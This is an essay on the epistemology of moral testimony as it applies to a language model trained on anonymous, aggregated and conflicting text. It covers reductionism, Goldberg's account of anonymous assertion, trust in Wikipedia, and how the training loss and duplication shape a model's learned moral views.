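# Anonymous, aggregated and conflicting moral testimony in a training corpus

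## Testimony, moral testimony and the training corpus

In philosophy, testimony is someone saying or writing that something is true, taken as a reason to believe it. Moral testimony is testimony whose content is a moral claim, such as that an act is wrong. In the familiar case, the hearer knows the speaker. Suppose Owen tells Ruth, a friend of many years, that eating meat is wrong. She has seen whether he keeps his word and how he judges when his own interests are at stake, and she can ask him how he reached his view. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its first moral views by learning from an enormous body of text in which countless people give opinions on eating meat. Some call it murder, some call it natural, and some are only joking. The model usually cannot tell who these people were, it cannot question any of them, and their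 verdicts cannot all be true. Whether a moral belief formed this way can be justified depends on what justifies believing anyone's testimony, and on whether morality is a special case.

### Taking someone's word

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts as testimony every occasion on which one person tells another something, and it lists testimony with perception, memory and inference as a source of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who says that he has got a puppy. Suppose the friend is Owen again and the hearer is Ruth. If she believes him, her belief rests on his word, whereas it would rest on perception if she had seen the puppy herself.

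Ruth's belief is justified if it meets the standard for responsible, well-supported belief, whether or not it is true. Owen may be lying for the first time in his life, which would make her belief false but still justified. A lucky guess about his pets would be true without being justified. A defeater is a reason that cancels or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. Ruth might remember that Owen's lease forbids dogs, which is a reason to doubt that he has a puppy, or hear that he has been telling tall stories all week, which is a reason to doubt his word. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If Owen moved house last month, for example, the old lease no longer matters. An "undefeated defeater" is a reason for doubt that still stands once the hearer has taken everything she knows into account.

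Philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony, and the disagreement matters more for a machine trained on text than for a conversation between friends. C. A. J. Coady's definition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, required among other things that the speaker be competent to state the matter truly and address people who need evidence about it. Much of what people post online meets neither requirement. Elizabeth Fricker placed no restriction on the subject matter or on the speaker's relation to the facts. Jennifer Lackey distinguished between speaker and hearer testimony. A speaker testifies by reasonably intending to convey information, and a hearer receives testimony when the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey information, whatever the speaker intended.

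A definition of testimony fits language models only if it starts from the hearer's side. Someone who wrote a forum post about veal in 2009 was addressing the other members of the forum, not a computer program. If only the intended audience could receive testimony, a model trained on that post would have received none from it, and the question would disappear on a technicality. It should not, because a person at the next table who overhears Owen tell Ruth about the puppy learns about it just as she does.

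### Reductionism and anti-reductionism

A stranger at a bus stop tells Ruth that he has just got a puppy. She knows nothing about him, and nothing about the remark makes her suspicious. Almost everyone agrees that she may believe Owen, but philosophers disagree about whether she may believe the stranger. The two main theories of testimony give different answers.

Reductionism is the view that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if two conditions hold:

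- (a) the hearer has positive reasons for thinking the speaker's testimony reliable, and those reasons do not themselves ultimately rest on testimony;
- (b) the hearer has no undefeated defeater indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.

Reductionism requires that a hearer's reasons for trusting a speaker not rest ultimately on more testimony. If Ruth trusts Owen only because his sister vouches for him, she now needs a reason to trust his sister. Eventually her reasons must rest on something she has seen, remembered or worked out for herself. The view is called reductionism because it reduces justification from testimony to perception, memory and inference. For example, Ruth perceives that Owen said he had a puppy, remembers that his reports have generally been accurate, and infers that this one probably is too.

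Anti-reductionism (often called "non-reductionism") drops condition (a) and keeps condition (b). A hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if she has no undefeated defeater indicating that it is false or unlikely to be true. Ruth therefore has a right to believe the stranger at the bus stop, just as she has a right to believe her eyes without first checking her eyesight, but she loses that right once a reason for doubt turns up. Some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, also require the hearer to be on the lookout for defeaters, so that she would notice if the stranger began to contradict himself. This requirement excludes a hearer who has no reason to doubt only because she is incapable of noticing one.

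The labels come from Coady (1973), but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the positions to the eighteenth century. David Hume held that we trust witnesses only because we have observed that their reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid replied that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in small children and experience reduces it. He concluded that trust is innate. Few philosophers now accept Hume's position in full. Most of those on his side require some positive reasons for trust, but not enough confirmed reports to support the whole inference. The two conditions above are therefore best read as endpoints, with philosophers' actual positions between them. Critics object that reductionism makes justification too hard to get and that anti-reductionism excuses gullibility.

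Reductionists also differ over what the positive reasons must be about. A global reductionist requires reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Ruth would reason that Owen said he got a puppy and most people mostly say true things, so Owen got a puppy. A local reductionist thinks the premise about most people is too coarse, and requires reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Ruth would then reason from the fact that Owen usually tells the truth, especially about his pets. She can support that without asking anyone else, because the last time he announced a new animal, she went to his flat and saw it. The local version has the advantage of letting Ruth treat topics separately. Owen may be very reliable about his own pets and very unreliable about politics, and she couldn't learn either from how truthful people are in general. But the local version also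 requires much more information about the individual speaker, which Ruth has about Owen and nobody has about the author of an unsigned web page.

Hybrid views combine elements of both positions. Elizabeth Fricker at one time proposed that adults need positive reasons while children who are still developing do not, which lets a three-year-old learn about puppies from her parents. Lackey's hybrid view requires something of both hearer and speaker. The hearer needs some positive reasons, though only enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be a reliable reporter. Ruth probably meets her requirement at the bus stop, since people have little to gain from lying about puppies. She may never find out whether the stranger is reliable, but on Lackey's view her belief is justified only if he is.

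Both hybrids can be applied to a system in training, which raises the question of whether it is more like the adult or the child. Like a child, it starts with no experience against which to check what anyone says. But it takes in more text than an adult could read in many lifetimes, and by the end of training it has a great deal of material for comparing one writer with another.

### Why moral testimony seems different

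If someone tells Ruth that it is raining, she can simply believe it. If someone tells her that a war is unjust, simply believing it seems odd even when the speaker is honest and sensible, and most people would expect her to think the matter through. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, introduces the debate with this pair of cases. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives a similar example, in which a person may take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems important to decide for oneself whether it is permissible to eat them. The oddity arises with what Hills calls pure moral testimony, a bare verdict with no reasons attached. It does not arise when the hearer weighs the advice for herself, or when Ruth accepts Owen's verdict on the war only because he knows far more about the facts. Pessimists hold that relying on moral testimony is defective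 in a way that relying on other testimony is not, and optimists deny this. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, supports optimism with the everyday case of an engaged couple who are unsure whether they may fairly ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. Sliwa argues that nobody finds it disturbing if they ask a friend whose judgment they trust and accept the answer.

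Pessimists disagree about what is wrong with relying on moral testimony. On the unavailability view, moral testimony cannot supply knowledge, so Ruth does not come to know that the war is unjust by hearing it from someone, however reliable the speaker. On the unusability view, she can come to know it that way, but she would violate a further norm by relying on it, such as a norm that people should grasp for themselves the reasons behind their moral views. Of the two, only the unusability view is compatible with a theory on which a language model gets moral knowledge from the bare verdicts in its training text. Someone who holds that view could accept that the model's moral beliefs are epistemically sound and still object to its relying on them. Pessimism also does not follow from reductionism. As Fileva points out, a reductionist is content for people to believe a reliable witness about the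 rain, whereas many pessimists object to believing an equally reliable witness about the war. Fileva is a moderate pessimist, who holds that there is a presumption against moral deference but that good enough reasons can overturn it.

### What a language model reads

A training corpus is the body of text from which a language model first learns. Developers assemble it largely from the web, along with books, articles and other collections, then filter it and remove duplicates. It contains sermons, statutes, philosophy papers, advice columns, recipe blogs and a very large number of arguments between strangers. Moral claims appear throughout, but many are not assertions. For example, a novelist may give a cruel opinion to a villain, a columnist may quote an opponent to refute him, or a teenager may say something monstrous as a joke. Other claims come with full supporting arguments, so a model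 trained on text about eating meat is exposed to Peter Singer's reasons as well as bare verdicts. The corpus therefore mixes pure moral testimony, reasoned moral argument and much text that only resembles one or the other.

Modern AI models are networks of connected processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that their developers do not write out instructions for each task. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the model makes mistakes. A language model's task is to predict the next piece of text, which is a word or part of a word. Given the opening "Torturing a cat for fun is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the writer's next word was "wrong", the procedure alters the weights slightly to make "wrong" more probable after similar openings. This step repeats across the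 whole corpus.

This procedure measures how well predictions fit the text. If the writer's next word was "hilarious", the adjustment favours "hilarious", and nobody marks moral claims as true or false at this stage. This does not make the outcome arbitrary, just as learning by imitation does not make Ruth's native language arbitrary. But any connection between the system's moral views and the moral truth has to come through the people who wrote the text.

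Developers also work deliberately on a model's values in post-training, the later stage that shapes how it answers. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the character that the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and they describe the document as playing a crucial role in training. They expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because of the part human text plays in its training. When developers train a model to be honest or to avoid cruelty, then, they use ideas of honesty and cruelty that it already has from the corpus. Unlike most of the corpus, the constitution has named lead authors, who try to give reasons for what they ask. A view that a model owes to such a document therefore has a different kind of source from one it absorbed from a great many strangers. The puzzle about anonymous testimony concerns the views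 absorbed from strangers, in the earlier stage of training.

### The system as hearer

The hearer whose beliefs are in question is the trained system, not the person who reads its answers. The argument does not depend on whether the system has a mind. "The system believes that torturing an animal for amusement is wrong" means only that it treats this claim as true across questions and tasks. For example, it answers yes when a user asks whether the claim is true, objects to an essay that assumes the opposite, and forbids the practice without prompting when it drafts rules for a petting zoo. A system that affirmed the claim in conversation but ignored it in all other tasks would not believe it in this sense. Similarly, the system can have a reason to trust a certain kind of writer only if it treats such writers as reliable and this affects what it accepts from them.

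Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, argues that we should take seriously the idea that even human beings might get all their moral justification from other people's testimony. Many philosophers have thought this idea absurd. Jones points out that there are child prodigies in mathematics but none in ethics, as one would expect if moral justification came only through instruction. Jones adds that someone with no philosophical training may justifiably believe that kicking dogs for fun is wrong because their mother told them so. The obvious objection is that the first person to give moral testimony had nobody to learn from, and so seems to have had no justified moral belief to pass on. Jones replies that a hearer can learn something from a speaker who does not know it, and borrows Lackey's case of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution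 accurately without believing in it. On this account, the first speaker needed only to be reliable.

Jones's argument from prodigies is suggestive at best, since ethics may demand more experience of life than number theory does. A defender of the language model doesn't need the argument, however, because the model's case requires much less than Jones's thesis. It requires only that testimony can be the sole source for one particular hearer, whatever sources its informants had. The people who wrote the corpus could also draw on sympathy, reflection and experience. The comparison with the child is weaker in another respect. The child who learns not to kick dogs has a single informant, her mother, whom she knows, and she has probably heard a dog yelp, while a model that learns from text alone has only other people's descriptions of the sound.

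### An agreed claim and a contested claim

The moral claims that reach the system differ in how widely people agree on them. Nearly everyone who addresses the matter agrees that torturing an animal for amusement is wrong, and philosophers use similar claims, about burning cats or kicking dogs, as examples of the obvious. People disagree much more about whether eating meat is wrong, with many thoughtful people on each side. Both claims concern the treatment of animals, so if a theory of testimony approves one belief and not the other, the reason is probably the level of agreement rather than the subject.

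An adult whose only reason for believing that burning cats for fun is wrong is that somebody said so seems badly defective. Optimists about moral testimony answer that the defect is the adult's earlier ignorance, not the reliance on testimony, and Sliwa says the same about similar cases. A language model starts training with no views on anything, so on this account its need to learn from others that burning cats is wrong is not a sign of bad character, as it would be in an adult.

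The standard case for the contested claim is Eleanor, whom Sliwa takes from Hills's earlier work. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat, but she realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking further, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Sliwa agrees that something is wrong here but attributes it to the controversy, because relying on one person's word is doubtful on any disputed question, moral or not. If Sliwa is right, the system may be better placed than Eleanor in one respect, because it was trained on both sides of the dispute, but it is worse placed in another, because Eleanor knew whom she was asking.

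### Anonymity, aggregation and conflict

Three features separate the system's position from that of Ruth with Owen, and each raises a problem for a different part of the theories. The most obvious is anonymity. Ruth trusts Owen because of what she has learned about him over the years, and she can go back to him if he turns out to be wrong. For most of the text in a corpus, the system has no such person to go back to, either because the writer used a pseudonym or because the name was lost when somebody copied the page. The reductionist would have to find positive reasons for trusting this text in something other than an individual's track record.

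Aggregation is less obvious. Ruth hears one sentence from one man and either believes it or does not. The system never faces such a decision in training. Each passage slightly adjusts the same set of weights, and the result is a disposition to which a vast number of writers have contributed and which perhaps none of them would recognise as their own view. Theories of testimony, which refer to a "speaker" and "what the speaker says", were built for single acts of telling. It is not clear in advance who, if anyone, is the speaker when the system comes to believe that eating meat is wrong, that it is permissible, or that it is a matter of personal choice.

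Testimony can also conflict. If Owen says that he has a puppy and his sister says that he doesn't, Ruth has a defeater for each report and should visit the flat to check. On whether eating meat is wrong, the system has the equivalent of millions of people testifying on each side, and no similar observation that would settle the question. On torture for amusement, the testimony is nearly unanimous, but how strongly that agreement supports the judgment depends on whether people reached it independently or took it from one another.

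## What is lost when the speaker cannot be identified

Owen might tell Ruth something that he does not believe, or he might believe it and be wrong. Ruth therefore has to check both his sincerity and his competence, since one does not guarantee the other. She makes both checks almost without noticing when she talks to an old friend, but she cannot make either in the usual way when she reads a writer she cannot identify.

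### What the two checks require

Ruth can judge Owen's sincerity by watching his face and listening to his voice, although practised liars control both. His record is better evidence, since she knows how often he has said one thing and done another. Owen also knows before he speaks that he may lose a friend if he lies and she finds out, so she has some reason to think him sincere even when she can't read his face.

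Ruth can tell little about Owen's competence from his face, since mistaken people can look as confident as well-informed ones. She needs to know whether he is usually right on the subject and whether he was in a position to know this time. The simplest way to find out is to ask, "How do you know?" If Owen says that a neighbour has sold her dog, and explains that he saw her give the lead to the buyer, Ruth learns that he was in a position to know.

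Moral claims are harder to check in this way. Owen cannot say he saw that eating meat is wrong, so he has to give reasons, and once Ruth has weighed them she no longer relies only on his word. His moral record is also hard to score because she has no list of correct answers. She can still notice whether he condemns in others what he excuses in himself, and whether a good objection ever changes his mind, but only if she knows which verdicts are his.

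Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, sorts the information a hearer can use into four kinds: information about the speaker, the act of speaking, the content of the claim and its context. Ruth gets some of the first two from the stranger at the bus stop, because she can see and hear him. When she reads an article by a journalist she has never met, she can rely on context, since a serious newspaper supervises its writers to protect its reputation. An unsigned page on an unfamiliar website may leave her with only the content. If she knows nothing about the subject, she could not tell a made-up page from an honest one.

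### Why anonymity weakens an assertion

Goldberg's argument starts from a definition. A writer is anonymous to an audience if three conditions hold:

- (i) nobody in the audience is currently in a position to learn that this person wrote the message;
- (ii) the writer can reasonably expect that nobody in the audience will learn it;
- (iii) both of these things are true because the writer's identity is in some way hidden from the audience.

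The conditions are together sufficient for anonymity but not necessary. They cover most uses of pseudonyms, because a writer using one can reasonably expect readers not to discover who they are, even if a determined hacker could.

Goldberg next assumes that an epistemic norm governs assertion, the act of stating that something is so. Such a norm is a rule about the knowledge or evidence people need before they assert anything, and Goldberg assumes that every competent speaker knows assertion has one. Philosophers dispute how strict the rule is. Some think speakers must know what they assert, and others think adequate evidence is enough. The argument works with either version, since people who assert something present themselves as having good enough grounds for it.

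Speakers and hearers who know this rule expect certain things of each other. When Owen says the neighbour has sold her dog, Ruth expects him to accept that he ought to have good grounds, and Owen knows she does. If she asked how he knew and he shrugged and changed the subject, both would find this strange.

These expectations do not yet justify Ruth in believing him. On a modest view, she may assume only that Owen acknowledges a duty to have good grounds. On Angus Ross's more generous view, she may presume that he has them unless something suggests otherwise. Goldberg argues that a gap remains on either view. Even a hearer who may presume good grounds must watch for defeaters, which requires the kinds of information Ruth has about Owen. She also relies on the pressure other people put on a speaker to be careful. That pressure grows with the penalty for careless assertion and the chance of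 getting caught, and it works only on speakers who are aware of it.

Anonymity removes most of this. The writer knows that nobody can trace a careless claim back to its source, the reader knows that the writer knows this, and the writer can work out that the reader does. Each therefore expects less of the other, and the assertion loses part of its usual implied promise that someone has good grounds for it. The rule about assertion still applies, but nobody can enforce it. Goldberg concludes that readers have "generic grounds for skepticism" about anonymous assertions as a class. If two people with the same background knowledge receive the same claim from the same speaker, one in conversation and the other in an unsigned post, only the first might be justified in believing it.

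An expert on radiation can sometimes trust an unsigned post because she sees that nobody could have written it without knowing the subject. This does little to help a language model learn about morality. A reader recognises moral insight in an unsigned post by drawing on moral views she already has, and the model has none at the start of training. It acquires some during training, but from more text of the same kind.

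### Anonymous and unattributed text

The third condition in Goldberg's definition excludes cases like that of Sally, an imaginary author who self-publishes a book with her name on the cover. None of her readers looks at the cover, so none of them knows who wrote the book. Sally is not anonymous, because she has hidden nothing. Much of a training corpus is in the same position as her book. For example, software may copy the text of a columnist's signed article but drop the byline. The system then receives the article without attribution, even though the columnist did not write it anonymously.

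Paterson (2020), in *Sincerely, Anonymous*, counts speech as anonymised only when someone intentionally blocks the audience from identifying the speaker. Two people shouting their names at each other in a dark, noisy nightclub may fail to identify each other, but neither is speaking anonymously. Similarly, many ancient texts have lost their authors' names by accident, so "author unknown" describes them better than "anonymous". Paterson complains that Goldberg's word "hidden" leaves open whether the hiding must be intentional. This matters because a speaker who blocks her own identification is responsible for making it harder for others to check her credentials or ask questions, while a writer whose name was lost by accident is not. A whistleblower who fears retaliation may still have an excellent excuse for staying anonymous.

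It matters to a later reader whether the writer expected to be identified, which neither definition quite captures. Suppose Sally discovers that her readers never look at covers. Goldberg still counts her as not anonymous, but she now has as little to fear from those readers as an anonymous author would. Or suppose a developer deliberately deletes the names from signed articles to protect the writers' privacy. Somebody has then blocked the audience from identifying the speakers, as Paterson's definition requires, but the articles were written no less carefully, because the writers expected to answer for them.

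A system that learns from unattributed text is in much the same position as someone at the next table who overhears Owen talking to Ruth. The eavesdropper cannot question Owen or hold a lie against him, but Ruth can. Owen is careful because of her, and the eavesdropper benefits from that care. Similarly, when someone makes a claim on a forum, another member has often already asked "How do you know?", and the corpus may contain the answer along with the claim.

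A corpus also contains much truly anonymous text, often with nothing to distinguish it from the rest. Suppose someone gives Ruth a box of cuttings with all the names trimmed off. Half come from people who signed their work, and 90% of those are sincere and considered. The other half come from people who hid their identities, and only 60% of those are. If Ruth cannot tell which is which, she should give each cutting a 75% chance of being sincere and considered, which is too low for the signed ones and too high for the others. If nine-tenths of the box came from people who signed, the right figure would be 87%. The numbers are invented, but they show that Goldberg's grounds for doubt apply to a mixed corpus in proportion to its share of writers who hid their identities. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the whole corpus like graffiti or like a newspaper. A system that could use other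 clues, such as the site a text came from, would not have to rely on the average.

### The case for anonymity

The argument so far depends on the assumption that speakers make better claims when they must answer for them. Frost-Arnold argues in *Trustworthiness and Truth* that making people answer for what they write online also has drawbacks. Frost-Arnold judges a practice by how well it spreads true beliefs and weeds out false ones. By that standard, requiring real names can do harm, because people who fear punishment or embarrassment stop contributing what they know. Examples include citizens who report on drug violence in Mexico and women who record street harassment in Egypt through a site called HarassMap. If they fall silent, everyone else loses their reports and their criticism of other people's errors. Anonymity can also protect speakers from prejudice. Readers who would dismiss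 a woman's arguments as emotional may give them a fair hearing if they don't know she is a woman.

Frost-Arnold accepts that anonymity also encourages abuse, and cites figures for Wikipedia. In one study, 4% of edits were vandalism, and anonymous users made 97% of those. In another, anonymous users contributed about 31% of the page versions examined. If both figures held for the same set of edits, vandalism would be far more common among anonymous edits (about one in eight) than among the others (roughly one in six hundred), but the great majority of anonymous edits would still be free of it. Things other than penalties also keep people honest. In experiments Frost-Arnold describes, people who had just read a code of ethics or thought about their own moral values cheated less, even when nobody could have caught them.

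The case for anonymity is in one way stronger for moral claims than for factual ones. A reporter who invents a flood gets into trouble when people check. A false moral verdict is harder to expose, and people usually get into trouble for verdicts their neighbours dislike. The threat of a penalty therefore pushes moral speakers towards conformity at least as much as towards truth. Where people persecute gay couples, someone who thinks there is nothing wrong with being gay may say so only anonymously. The same goes for a cattle farmer's daughter who has decided that eating meat is wrong, and for a member of a vegan society who has privately decided that it isn't. A corpus without anonymous text would make each of these communities look more united than it is.

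However, candour guarantees only sincerity. The farmer's daughter may say exactly what she thinks and still be mistaken. Anonymity also adds much less to testimony that torturing an animal for amusement is wrong, because almost anyone can safely say so under their own name. People who want to say the opposite do need anonymity, but many of them only want to shock. Anonymous abuse can also drive away the vulnerable speakers whom anonymity was supposed to protect. Frost-Arnold concedes that anonymity may bring no net benefit without norms of civility, and recommends that communities adopt and enforce such norms. It is too late for the developer of a corpus to do this, because the conversations are over and the people who gave up have left no text.

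### Pseudonyms

Many online writers are only partly anonymous. Paterson describes a pseudonym as a partial block, which lets an audience connect everything someone does under that name with each other but not with the rest of the person's life. Lois Lane, for example, knows a good deal about Superman without knowing that he is her colleague Clark Kent.

A person can build a reputation under a pseudonym. Suppose Hazel has answered questions on an animal-welfare forum for ten years. The other members don't know her legal name, but they can compare what she says today with what she said last spring, ask her to explain herself, and stop listening if she turns out to be a fraud. She therefore has ten years of goodwill to lose, unlike someone who opens an account for a single post and then abandons it, although that person's name may look just like hers.

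A good reputation under a pseudonym does not support everything its owner says. Goodwin, in *The Authority of Wikipedia*, recalls a respected Wikipedia editor who claimed to be a tenured professor of theology but was a 24-year-old who had dropped out of community college. His fellow editors could judge his edits but not his claims about himself. De Laat, in *Open Source Production of Encyclopedias*, describes an automated system, designed by computer scientists, that raises Wikipedia contributors' reputation scores when later editors leave their text intact and lowers them when others delete it. This makes sense for dates and chemical formulas, because later editors can look them up. For moral verdicts, a similar score would mostly measure how many people already agreed.

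If the corpus drops Hazel's username, or if training does not link her posts, ten years of answers become several thousand separate pieces of unattributed text. The posts still reflect the care she took, since she wrote for people who would remember, but the system loses the record by which her fellow members judged her.

### The Wikipedia precedent

Wikipedia is philosophers' best-studied case of trust in unidentified authors. Tollefsen (2009), in *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony*, asks who, if anyone, is testifying when someone reads an entry. The entry might be a collection of statements by individuals, or the speaker might be the Wikipedia community, much as a committee can issue a report that none of its members would have written alone. Tollefsen had already argued that groups can testify and that a reductionist account of testimony can extend to them. De Laat agrees that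 readers of a mature entry receive group testimony, but points out that each edit is first an individual's testimony, and the other editors must decide whether to keep it.

Wray doubts that such a process deserves much confidence. Scientists stake their reputations on what they publish, whereas Wikipedia's contributors lose nothing when their claims turn out to be false, and the speed of the medium encourages gossip and jokes. In a post reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Defending Wikipedia's methodology*, Joseph Reagle replied that Wray had ignored the rules Wikipedia depends on. Editors must write from a neutral point of view, make their claims verifiable and add no original research. Reagle has a point, since shared rules can partly substitute for personal reputation.

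*On Trusting Wikipedia* (Magnus 2009) reports a test in which Magnus inserted 28 small falsehoods into the biographies of philosophers. Within 48 hours, other editors had removed or questioned ten of them (36%), and Magnus then removed the rest. He also argues that Wikipedia interferes with the ways readers normally judge a website. Expert-sounding writing is a poor guide because volunteers tidy up careless contributions until they sound expert too. Readers can't rely on absurd claims to warn them, because editors have already deleted those and left the plausible errors. Testing the source on what they already know also helps less, because other readers know the same things and will have corrected those passages.

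Goodwin accepts much of this and still thinks it reasonable to consult Wikipedia. She does not think the expertise of the editors, the wisdom of crowds or the site's track record gives readers adequate reason to trust it, so she appeals to what she calls pragmatic grounds. People trust a bank with their wages because of contracts, courts and government guarantees, not because bankers are wise. Similarly, Wikipedia's readers can see volunteers writing policies, patrolling recent changes and putting warnings on bad articles. A warning that an article lacks sources is a reason to doubt that article, but it is also evidence that somebody is looking after the encyclopedia. Visible effort may be worth less than Goodwin thinks, since dedicated editors can still be wrong, but readers can at least see from it what the editors are trying to do.

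Even this modest ground for trust is missing from a training corpus. Wikipedia's editors share the aim of writing an accurate encyclopedia. The people whose words end up in a corpus were trying to win arguments, sell shoes, comfort friends or pass the time, and most had no idea they were contributing to anything. They followed no common procedure and corrected no common text. A correction on Wikipedia replaces the error for the next reader, but when a blogger withdraws a cruel opinion, the original post usually stays up, and both posts may enter the corpus along with other people's copies of the first. The system can learn from the retraction, but it may not give it more weight than the original.

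Goldberg describes an arrangement in which a trusted group shields anonymous speakers, lets through only worthy assertions and takes responsibility for them, as a newspaper does with its confidential sources. Developers also filter text, with an aim and a procedure, but a developer who removes spam and duplicates has not vouched for the opinions that are left. Wikipedia's editors, whose articles corpora commonly include, do not vouch for moral opinions either. Under their neutrality rule, an article on the ethics of eating meat should report what people have argued on each side without giving a verdict. So although Wikipedia is the best-supervised text in the corpus and a good source of information about moral debate, it is a poor source of moral testimony.

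### Insincerity in moral text

Factual checks sometimes expose an insincere writer even when nobody knows the writer's name. In 2011 a blog called *A Gay Girl in Damascus* won a large following in the West. Its supposed author, Amina Arraf, described life as a lesbian during the Syrian uprising, until a post announced that armed men had kidnapped her. As Frost-Arnold recounts, a gay Syrian blogger grew suspicious because nobody he asked in the lesbian community had met her. Other people then found property records, internet addresses and photographs that led to Tom MacMaster, an American man living in Edinburgh who had invented Arraf.

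If MacMaster had merely posted that eating meat is wrong, without believing it, investigators would have had nothing to look for. His post would have been identical to one by someone who had agonised over the question for years. Insincere testimony is not always worthless, since Lackey's creationist teacher at least follows a reliable curriculum. But a troll chooses moral claims for the outrage they will cause, regardless of whether they are true.

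Irony raises a different difficulty, because the ironist wants at least some readers to realise that the words aren't sincere. In 1729 Jonathan Swift anonymously published *A Modest Proposal*, which recommended that the Irish poor sell their children as food. Readers recognise the satire largely because they are certain that no decent person could mean it. They recognise a joke in the same way when an unsigned post calls torturing cats a fine hobby. A reader who does not yet know that torturing cats is wrong has to rely on tone, replies and surrounding text. On contested questions, even a morally experienced reader may be unable to tell whether a statement is sincere. "Of course a cow's life matters as much as mine" could come from a sincere vegan or from somebody mocking one, and someone who knew the speaker would know at once which was meant.

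Fiction is easier to recognise in the book it was written for. Magnus mentions an eight-year-old boy who practised creative writing by adding invented stories to Wikipedia entries. An editor can eventually delete such stories because they conflict with what happened. When someone copies a villain's speech praising cruelty from a novel onto a page of quotations, an editor has no such conflict to notice. The novelist never asserted what the villain says, and the copy may be accurate.

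Anonymity would reduce one kind of moral insincerity. A person who signs his name may condemn meat-eaters more to win his friends' approval than to say what he thinks, and he would have little reason to do so if they couldn't tell who was speaking. But anonymity makes insincere advocacy harder to detect. A campaigner may privately think that eating meat is sometimes acceptable but write that it is always wrong, because a simple message wins more recruits. A publicist for a meat company may write that it is perfectly fine because that is the job. Goodwin suggests asking why people are offering their views and what they have to lose if they are wrong. Wikipedia readers can sometimes find out, because a tool called WikiScanner matches the internet addresses behind unsigned edits with the organisations that own them. An unsigned paragraph about meat in a training corpus usually comes with no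 address, and it may contain no false statistic that would expose the publicist.

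## How training combines many writers into one answer

Ruth can keep Owen's report about the puppy apart from his sister's denial and decide later whom to believe. Training instead mixes the effects of all the writers' words, and a mathematical rule determines how much each text counts.

### The training loss

The training loss is the average, over all N pieces of text in the corpus, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next:

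L = −(1/N) Σ ln q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th piece of text, and q is the probability the model gives it based on everything before it. The loss is 0.01 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) when q is 0.99, and 4.61 nats when q is 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

Suppose that 100 texts discuss eating meat in the same words up to the last one, and that 70 of them end with "permissible" and 30 with "wrong". A model that gives "permissible" a probability of q pays −ln q on each of the 70 and −ln(1 − q) on each of the 30, so its average cost is:

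L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If 70% of texts give one answer and 30% give the other, a model that assigns the majority answer a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of about 0.61 nats per answer. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.50 and to 1.39 at 0.99. Moving from 0.70 to 0.99 reduces the loss on each majority text by only about a third of a nat, but increases it on each minority text by more than three nats.

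A prediction of 0.70 gives the lowest loss. The slope of L(q) is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is negative below 0.70, zero at 0.70 and positive above it, so the loss falls until q reaches the frequency in the texts and then rises. For any split and any number of possible next words, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the texts. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. The divergence is zero only when the two match. In the example, the constant is 0.61, and the divergence at a prediction of 0.99 is 0.78.

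*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining, the usual name for this first stage, as approximating the distribution of text in a corpus. The corpus inevitably contains errors and half-truths, and a model that matches it will reproduce them. A perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of data, so real models only come near it. They also have to generalise. In practice, no hundred texts about meat are identical except for the last word, so the model in effect pools texts that resemble one another.

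Minority opinions survive this process. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes log loss as a measure of coverage, because a model can achieve a low loss only if it leaves some probability for everything people wrote, including trolls' jokes and villains' speeches. If one text in 100 on torturing animals for amusement calls it a fine hobby, the best prediction gives that answer a probability of 1%, whether or not the writer meant it.

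### Texts, not people

The formula averages over pieces of text rather than people, so Hazel counts several thousand times for her ten years of forum answers, and a member who read every answer and silently disagreed does not count at all. Longer texts also count more. If a book repeats its conclusion in every chapter, the model has to predict that conclusion many times, compared with once for a one-line comment.

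Copying can even reverse a majority. Consider again a corpus in which 70 texts call eating meat permissible and 30 call it wrong. If other websites publish 50 copies of one of the 30, the corpus then has 80 texts that call it wrong and still 70 that call it permissible. The best prediction for "wrong" rises from 0.30 to 0.53, although nobody has changed their mind or newly joined the discussion.

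Developers remove many duplicates, mainly because a model gains little from rereading the same page. Most start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a new snapshot of the public web about once a month. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, attributes the duplicates to repeated crawls of the same site, near-copies on different sites and standard text that recurs everywhere. *FLUX* (2026) discarded about 34% of the text from two snapshots as near-duplicate. *K2-V2* (2025) compared documents across 99 snapshots and kept one from each cluster of near-copies. A procedure like that would delete the fifty extra copies and restore the split of 70 to 30.

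Some corpora are cleaned less thoroughly. The developers of FineWeb, a large public corpus drawn from Common Crawl, removed duplicates within each snapshot but not across snapshots, because models trained on the more thoroughly cleaned version performed worse. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of state-media articles with the same level of duplication. Keeping only one version per web address reduces its English articles from 79 million to 21 million, but its articles in other languages only from 39 million to 37 million. An English article therefore appears in the collection almost four times on average, and an article in another language barely more than once.

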